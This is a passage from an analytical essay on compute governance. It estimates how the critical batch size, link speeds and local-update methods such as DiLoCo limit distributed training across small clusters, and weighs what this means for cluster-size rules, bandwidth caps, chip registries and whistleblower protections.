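With 10-second exchanges, the turning point is about 920 clusters, or 14,700 H100s, and the run takes 50 days. Lengthening the exchanges to 10 minutes lowers the turning point to about 15 clusters, and the run then takes more than eight years. Even with unlimited clusters, 10-minute exchanges would keep the run at about two years.

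Training runs rarely exceed six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and software risk becoming obsolete. If each step requires a 10-minute exchange between clusters, six months allows about 26,000 steps. By Zhang and colleagues' law, matching small-batch training on 1 trillion tokens takes at least that many steps, so no number of clusters could match small-batch training on more tokens within six months.

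### If the batch limit is wrong

The least certain input is B_crit, because 15 trillion tokens is hundreds of times more data than Zhang and colleagues trained on. Suppose B_crit is five times smaller, at 28 million tokens, which is also the figure a reader would get by mistaking a published B_20 for B_crit. The minimum amount of data stays the same, so S_min is five times larger. With 10-second exchanges, the turning point falls to about 180 clusters and the floor rises to 63 days. With 10-minute exchanges, the turning point is about 3 clusters and the floor is more than ten years.

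The error matters little for a developer with few clusters. With 10-second exchanges, a run on ten clusters would take about 1,760 days instead of 1,410, while a run on 1,000 clusters would take 128 days instead of 48.

Over the working range for B_crit, again with 10-second exchanges, the turning point rises from about 660 clusters at 100 million tokens to about 2,000 at 300 million, and the floor falls from about 17 days to about 6. An optimizer that tolerates larger batches, as Muon seems to, would lower the floor if it reduced the minimum number of steps.

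The formula also assumes that clusters stop computing while they exchange gradients. If they could do both at once, each step would take as long as the slower of the two, and the shortest training time would be S_min × t × (1 + B_crit τ/(nt)). At the turning point the run would take 25 days instead of 50, but the floor would not change.

### Data needs past the turning point

A larger batch also increases the data a run needs. The next table shows this for 10-second exchanges, with the best batch size for each number of clusters.

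| Clusters | Batch, in millions of tokens | Data, in trillions of tokens | Days | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 28 | 18 | 452 | 83% |
| 230 | 69 | 22.5 | 113 | 67% |
| 920 | 138 | 30 | 50 | 50% |
| 3,680 | 277 | 45 | 28 | 33% |
| 14,700 | 553 | 75 | 20 | 20% |
| 92,000 | 1,380 | 165 | 15 | 9% |

Going from 920 to 3,680 clusters saves 22 days. The next fourfold increase saves 8 days and requires another 30 trillion tokens. Total computation grows with the data, from 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 37 clusters to 1.3 × 10²⁵ with 920 and 6.9 × 10²⁵ with 92,000.

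A developer might run out of text first. The run with 3,680 clusters would need more than the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on in one of the largest disclosed runs. The developer could train on the same text several times, but large batches do more harm when text is repeated.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* describes experiments in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens. However long it trained, its lowest loss was 2.977 with batches of 262,000 tokens and 3.124 with batches eight times as large. Smaller batches on fewer GPUs could also reach a lower loss than larger batches on more GPUs within the same deadline. The formula leaves out this effect because it is based on the assumption that a large batch can reach any loss a small one can, given enough steps and fresh data.

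### An extrapolation for local-update training

Few developers would exchange gradients at every step if each exchange took ten minutes. Most would use DiLoCo or a similar method, for which Epoch AI's extrapolation is far more optimistic, at 1.5 times the computation with 8 replicas and 6 times with 10,000.

These two figures fit a power law. If the computation penalty for using n clusters grows as n^p, then 8^p = 1.5 gives p ≈ 0.195, and 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6. Training speed is the number of clusters divided by this penalty, so it grows as about n^0.8. Under this power law, each doubling of the clusters makes training about 1.75 times as fast, and training time has no minimum.

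Charles and colleagues also published a formula for loss across all their model sizes and replica counts, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Because they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows as N². Offsetting the increase in loss from extra replicas therefore takes M^0.236 times as much computation, or 1.6 times as much at 8 replicas and almost 9 times at 10,000. Epoch AI's figure is somewhat lower, but the two are close given how far both extrapolate.

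The next table gives times in days for the 70-billion-parameter run under the n^0.8 rule and under the formula for exchanges at every step.

| Clusters | Every step, t = 10 seconds | Every step, t = 600 seconds | Local updates, n^0.8 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,410 | 3,770 | 1,810 |
| 100 | 204 | 1,460 | 284 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 951 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 813 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 772 | 1.1 |

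At around 1,000 clusters, the rule happens to agree with the formula for 10-second exchanges. At 10,000 clusters, the rule gives a third of the time that the formula gives for 10-second exchanges, and less than a hundredth of the time that it gives for 10-minute exchanges.

### Why the two models disagree

Part of the gap comes from how often the clusters communicate. The n^0.8 rule covers only computation. If clusters exchange updates every H steps, the average communication time per step is t/H instead of t. A 10-minute exchange every 100 steps averages 6 seconds per step, which moves the formula's turning point from 15 clusters to about 1,500 and the floor from 750 days to 7.5.

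The saving in communication is well established, but the 7.5-day figure is based on the assumption that a step a cluster takes alone is as productive as a synchronised one.

In the formula, reaching a given loss takes at least S_min sequential steps, however large the batch. The n^0.8 rule has no such minimum because it extrapolates from runs with at most 8 replicas, too few to reveal one.

The run time should still have a floor. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows only as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas. If a single replica works best with batches of 4 million tokens, 10,000 replicas would work best with about 92 million in total, or 9,200 per cluster. Finishing in the rule's 7 days would require almost a million steps of 0.6 seconds each, with fewer than 600 tokens per chip. The DeepMind textbook's minimum for its TPU was 850 tokens per chip, even using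 all the chip's links, so H100s would probably run well below their assumed speed at that size. With 100,000 replicas, each cluster's share would be about 2,000 tokens, half of a typical passage. A developer could give each cluster more, but the total batch would then exceed its best size, and the saving in steps would diminish as it does in ordinary training.

MuLoCo supports this view, since its largest workable total batch was about the same from 1 to 16 replicas. Local-update training therefore probably has a floor on run time too, much lower than the floor for training with a 10-minute exchange at every step. Nobody has measured the local-update floor for a large model.

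### Tests with up to 128 replicas

Two recent studies used far more than 16 replicas, though only with small models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million parameters on up to 128 replicas and one with 512 million on up to 64, synchronising the replicas every 30 steps. They also introduced IsoLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that replaces the singular values of each weight matrix's averaged update with their mean, so that a few strong directions cannot dominate.

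Comparing these results with the n^0.8 rule requires converting loss into computation. Under Charles and colleagues' law for data-parallel training, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a 1.23-fold difference in computation. The table shows the computation each method used as a rough multiple of what data-parallel AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

| Replicas | n^0.8 rule | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
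|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 24 | – | – |

The rule works well at 8 replicas but is much too optimistic for plain DiLoCo at 64 and 128. For the smaller model, going from 64 to 128 replicas nearly tripled the penalty. By this measure, 128 replicas do less useful work in a given time than 32.

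IsoLoCo's penalty is lower than the rule predicts, partly because IsoLoCo is a better optimizer even with one replica. Measured against its own single-replica run, however, its penalty at 64 replicas is about 2.7, slightly higher than the rule predicts.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* reports that the effect of adding replicas depends on the optimizer inside each one. With 96 replicas and 512 million parameters, loss was higher than in the same optimizer's data-parallel run by 12% for AdamW, 8% for Muon, and only 2% for SPlus, which applies sign descent in a rotated set of directions. But SPlus was a weaker optimizer to begin with, and its loss at 96 replicas was 3.9% higher than in the study's best data-parallel run, which used SOAP. That is a penalty of about 2.2, compared with 2.4 under the n^0.8 rule. The rule therefore looks reasonable up to about a hundred replicas with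 a suitable optimizer.

The same study tested averaging the replicas' parameters after every step. With 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, AdamW's loss was still 9.6% above the data-parallel result, compared with 11.4% when the replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The comparison is not exact because the outer optimizers differed. But most of the penalty seems to arise before the replicas average their work, so synchronising more often would not remove it.

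These results don't show what would happen with 70 billion parameters. Both studies kept the total batch fixed as they added replicas. In the 128-replica run, each replica had only two passages of 2,048 tokens per step, a much harsher condition than a developer with a large total batch would face. The penalty also shrinks as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that 8 replicas roughly matched data-parallel training at 2 to 9 billion parameters. Fitting a power law to that result would imply almost no penalty even for 10,000 replicas, which shows how unreliable it is to extrapolate from 8.

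A better test would train a model with several billion parameters on hundreds of replicas, increase the total batch size as replicas are added, and count the steps needed to reach a fixed loss. Testing the formula for exchanges at every step would instead require checking whether the trade-off curve holds at batches of 100 million tokens or more.

### The data movement and latency limits of 2024

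Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had already combined a minimum number of steps with a minimum time per step to estimate how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months. Their estimate was for data centres with fast links.

Their hard limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message or calculation takes, however little data it involves. A transformer processes its layers in order. In their simplified model, each layer needs two successive matrix multiplications on the forward pass and two successive rounds of multiplications on the backward pass. A step therefore takes at least 4 × L × t_L, where L is the number of layers and t_L is the minimum time for one multiplication and the communication that follows it. They measured about 4.5 microseconds for a very small multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip and doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for the network. At that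 latency, a step through a 100-layer model takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

A model with N parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, takes 20N/B steps. Fitting these into the available time, t_train, gives

N ≤ (B/L) × t_train/(80 t_L).

With batches of 4 million tokens, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train, roughly 500,000 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this estimate approximate, since any error in the batch size, the number of layers or the latency is squared in the calculation.

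Efficiency starts to fall much earlier. Spreading a run over more chips cuts its matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, until moving the numbers takes longer than multiplying them. In simulations of H100 systems, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when training runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between machines would raise this threshold to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and also cutting all latencies to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

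The assumed growth of the critical batch size affects the estimate even more than the hardware does. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows as the one-sixth power of training compute. With a faster growth law published by DeepSeek, the efficiency limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI also tried a law that Zhang and colleagues had published only days before the study, and the same model then gave a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 150 times the original estimate. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) describes a simulator that lets users try other assumptions, but it uses the same model and also assumes ideal conditions.

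These limits are much higher than the ones for scattered clusters because the steps can be much shorter. The 108,500 steps of the 70-billion-parameter run would take about six and a half minutes at 3.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 12.5 days at 10 seconds per step. In a data centre, the minimum number of steps becomes a hard limit only for runs far larger than any yet attempted, but it already limits runs of today's size on clusters that exchange gradients at every step over slow links.

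## What the limit means for rules on cluster size and links

A government cannot change the minimum number of steps in a training run, but its rules can make each step slower. A rule might set the size below which owners need not declare a cluster, or limit the speed of the links between clusters. If the clusters exchange gradients at every step, the simple formula implies that slower links reduce the maximum amount of hardware a run can usefully employ, but smaller clusters do not.

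At the turning point, the number of clusters is n = B_crit τ/t. A cluster that performs F operations per second takes τ = 6N/F seconds per token for a model with N parameters. The total computing capacity of the clusters is therefore

nF = 6N × B_crit/t.

The size of each cluster cancels out, so for a given model the total depends only on B_crit and the synchronisation time. On either side of the turning point, too, a fixed amount of hardware takes equally long however many clusters share it. The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter example.

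| Chips per cluster | Time per exchange | Clusters at the turning point | H100s in total | Days at the turning point | Days with unlimited clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 seconds | 920 | 14,700 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 1,840 | 14,700 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 100 seconds | 92 | 1,470 | 502 | 126 |

Halving the permitted cluster size doubles the number of clusters but does not delay the run. If exchanges are ten times slower, the turning point comes at a tenth as much hardware, and the run there takes ten times as long. The total computation at the turning point is the same in every row, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so slower links delay this run but do not make it impossible.

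These figures assume that an exchange among 1,840 clusters takes no longer than one among 920. They also assume that every cluster can hold a replica and that extra replicas do not reduce quality, and cluster size affects both of these.

### Replica counts and the memory criterion

Splitting the same hardware into smaller clusters makes local-update training less efficient because it creates more replicas. Under the n^0.8 rule, the computation penalty grows as n^0.195, so dividing the hardware into five times as many clusters requires about 37% more computation. Tests of plain DiLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model suggest a steeper penalty, though it would probably be smaller for larger models.

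Memory is a firmer constraint. Sixteen H100s can hold a replica of at most 80 billion parameters, and halving the memory halves that limit. To train a model too large for one cluster, a developer would have to spread each replica over several clusters, as Pluralis did.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory criterion to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have that much in total. The rule is stricter for chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100, because fewer of them fit in an unregistered cluster.

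MIRI estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many clusters to train a frontier-scale model in secret. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so it is about as uncertain as the n^0.8 rule. By that rule, five times as many replicas would be only a modest handicap. The extra clusters would probably matter more for detection, since technicians have to set up and maintain every site. If inspectors had an independent 1% chance of finding each cluster, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 and a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of 500. Real chances would not be independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

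*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it is not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size further, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. A smaller permitted size would also not lower the ceiling in the simple formula.

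### A cap on links in monitored facilities

Link limits can also apply to chips in facilities that inspectors already monitor. Training replicas have to exchange gradients, while machines running a finished model (inference) mostly receive and send text. A low enough cap on traffic between groups of chips could therefore allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that a group of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B needs to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second in ordinary training, but only about 85 kilobytes per second in inference. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction. Even assuming that less frequent exchanges and compression could each cut training traffic a hundredfold, they estimated that the cap would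 make training about 100 times slower, which was their aim.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, over a 100-gigabit link and recorded the traffic between them.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
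| DiLoCo, with exchanges every 500 steps | almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | about 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Generating images | up to about 700 kilobytes per second |

One proposal set a threshold of 1 megabyte per second, eight times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its traffic still spiked far above the threshold, and the monitor flagged the spikes. A hard cap at the same level would also slow DiLoCo. Sending an update for the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take about 4.4 hours, which adds an average of 32 seconds to each of the 500 steps between exchanges.

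The experiment used only two replicas, so it provides evidence about the overhead of exchanges but not about the batch limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a starting point and list several reservations. Four chips and small models are a poor substitute for a data centre. The monitor was software on the developer's own machines, so a dishonest developer could easily falsify the readings. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the cap, so a real system would need exceptions. (At Scher and Thiergart's limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days.) The experiment did not cover reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A cap between machines also cannot stop a small model from training inside one of them.

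### Does the batch limit make a cap more reliable?

A developer with slow links could exchange gradients less often by taking fewer steps with larger batches, but the critical batch size limits how much this helps. An unlimited batch would halve the number of steps for a run at B_crit and divide it by six for a run at B_20. The largest batch for Llama 3.1 405B was about a seventh of the B_crit that *Power Lines* implies, so larger batches could have cut its steps about eightfold.

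Cutting the steps eightfold would not be enough to overcome Scher and Thiergart's cap. They estimate that each step of the Llama run takes 6.2 seconds, so its 1.1 million steps would take about 79 days. At a hundredth of the speed, the run would take more than 20 years. With an eightfold cut in steps, it would still take more than two and a half years and would need an impossibly large amount of data. For verification, the most useful consequence of the critical batch size is that larger batches reduce communication less than tenfold, so regulators can allow for that reduction in advance.

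Scher and Thiergart cannot put a similar bound on other improvements. Their cap already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, but a further hundredfold reduction would cancel the slowdown. They expect that regulators will have to revise the limits as methods improve, though they doubt training will ever need as little communication as inference.

Others are more pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training is now possible with a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also discusses Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over distributed computing in general. The review considers this the most serious sceptical position and warns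 that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Scaling alone could not make them undetectable, since governments could still track the chips, but the warning is reasonable for any rule that depends on spotting large sites or fast links.

Even without better compression, a cap could weaken if developers used more of their compute to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that this work is easier to divide than pre-training. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that link limits would not prevent a developer from generating training data, which could become most of the cost of a model. The batch limit would still apply to the updates, but they would be a smaller part of the work.

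Developers can also offset the limit by training for longer. If a rule slows training fourfold, a three-month run still takes only a year. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not consider longer runs a major concern if the cap slows training about 100-fold. A weaker limit is harder to defend, especially in an agreement that Scher and colleagues think might have to last for decades.

Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. After two years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 10²³ at the low rate and 3 × 10²⁰ at the high one. The second figure is below the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

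Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggest that distributed training could exceed existing compute thresholds without triggering monitoring requirements. Rahman's recommended countermeasures include limits on both memory and computing capacity, as well as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, which do not depend on how training works.

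### Inferences a regulator can safely make

A regulator can use the critical batch size to estimate the shortest possible duration of a run that exchanges gradients at every step. It is cautious to use the high end of the range for B_crit, because a higher B_crit means fewer steps. For example, each uncompressed exchange in the 70-billion-parameter run takes 90 seconds at the draft agreement's 25 gigabits per second. With a B_crit of 300 million tokens, the run needs at least 50,000 steps and therefore at least 52 days, compared with 113 days for the 138 million tokens used earlier.

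Both figures are below six months, so the speed limit in the definition would not by itself stop such a run from finishing in a practical time. Compression would shorten the exchanges further. The minimum also does not apply to local-update training.

It would be unsafe for a government to use the critical batch size to set a number of clusters it can ignore. A run with more clusters than that wastes computation but still finishes somewhat sooner, and a run with fewer can reach the same result if given more time.

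A regulator also cannot use the batch limit to find out whether undeclared chips exist. The 14,700 H100s at the turning point in the example are a tiny number by industry standards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of them. Epoch AI has traced far more to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

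Sites become hard to find directly long before they are as small as 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. They expect chip tracking to work much better at lower thresholds, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and governments can track each chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one.

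*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of advanced chips, and each chip could have a unique digital identity. Inspectors could then check whether the chips were where the registry listed them. MIRI's proposal would also let the United States and China demand inspections of particular sites, which might uncover evidence linking one cluster to others.

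Rented chips need a different check, because the registry would show them in a cloud provider's data centre no matter who was using them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect a customer who splits a run to stay below a reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more doubtful about detecting runs split across several providers, unless the providers share information.

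Whistleblowers can report what a count of chips would not show, such as what the chips are for. MIRI argues that a large secret network would involve too many technicians for all of them to stay silent. That seems plausible, but it assumes the technicians know what they are working on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists making sure that employees know this among the main challenges, along with giving them a safe way to communicate and a reason to come forward. As a precedent, it cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research describes whistleblower protections as easy to introduce because they require no new technology.

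A chip registry is harder to introduce late. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. But every chip sold before then without a record adds to that search, and Barnett thinks that the wide spread of AI hardware may be effectively irreversible once it happens.
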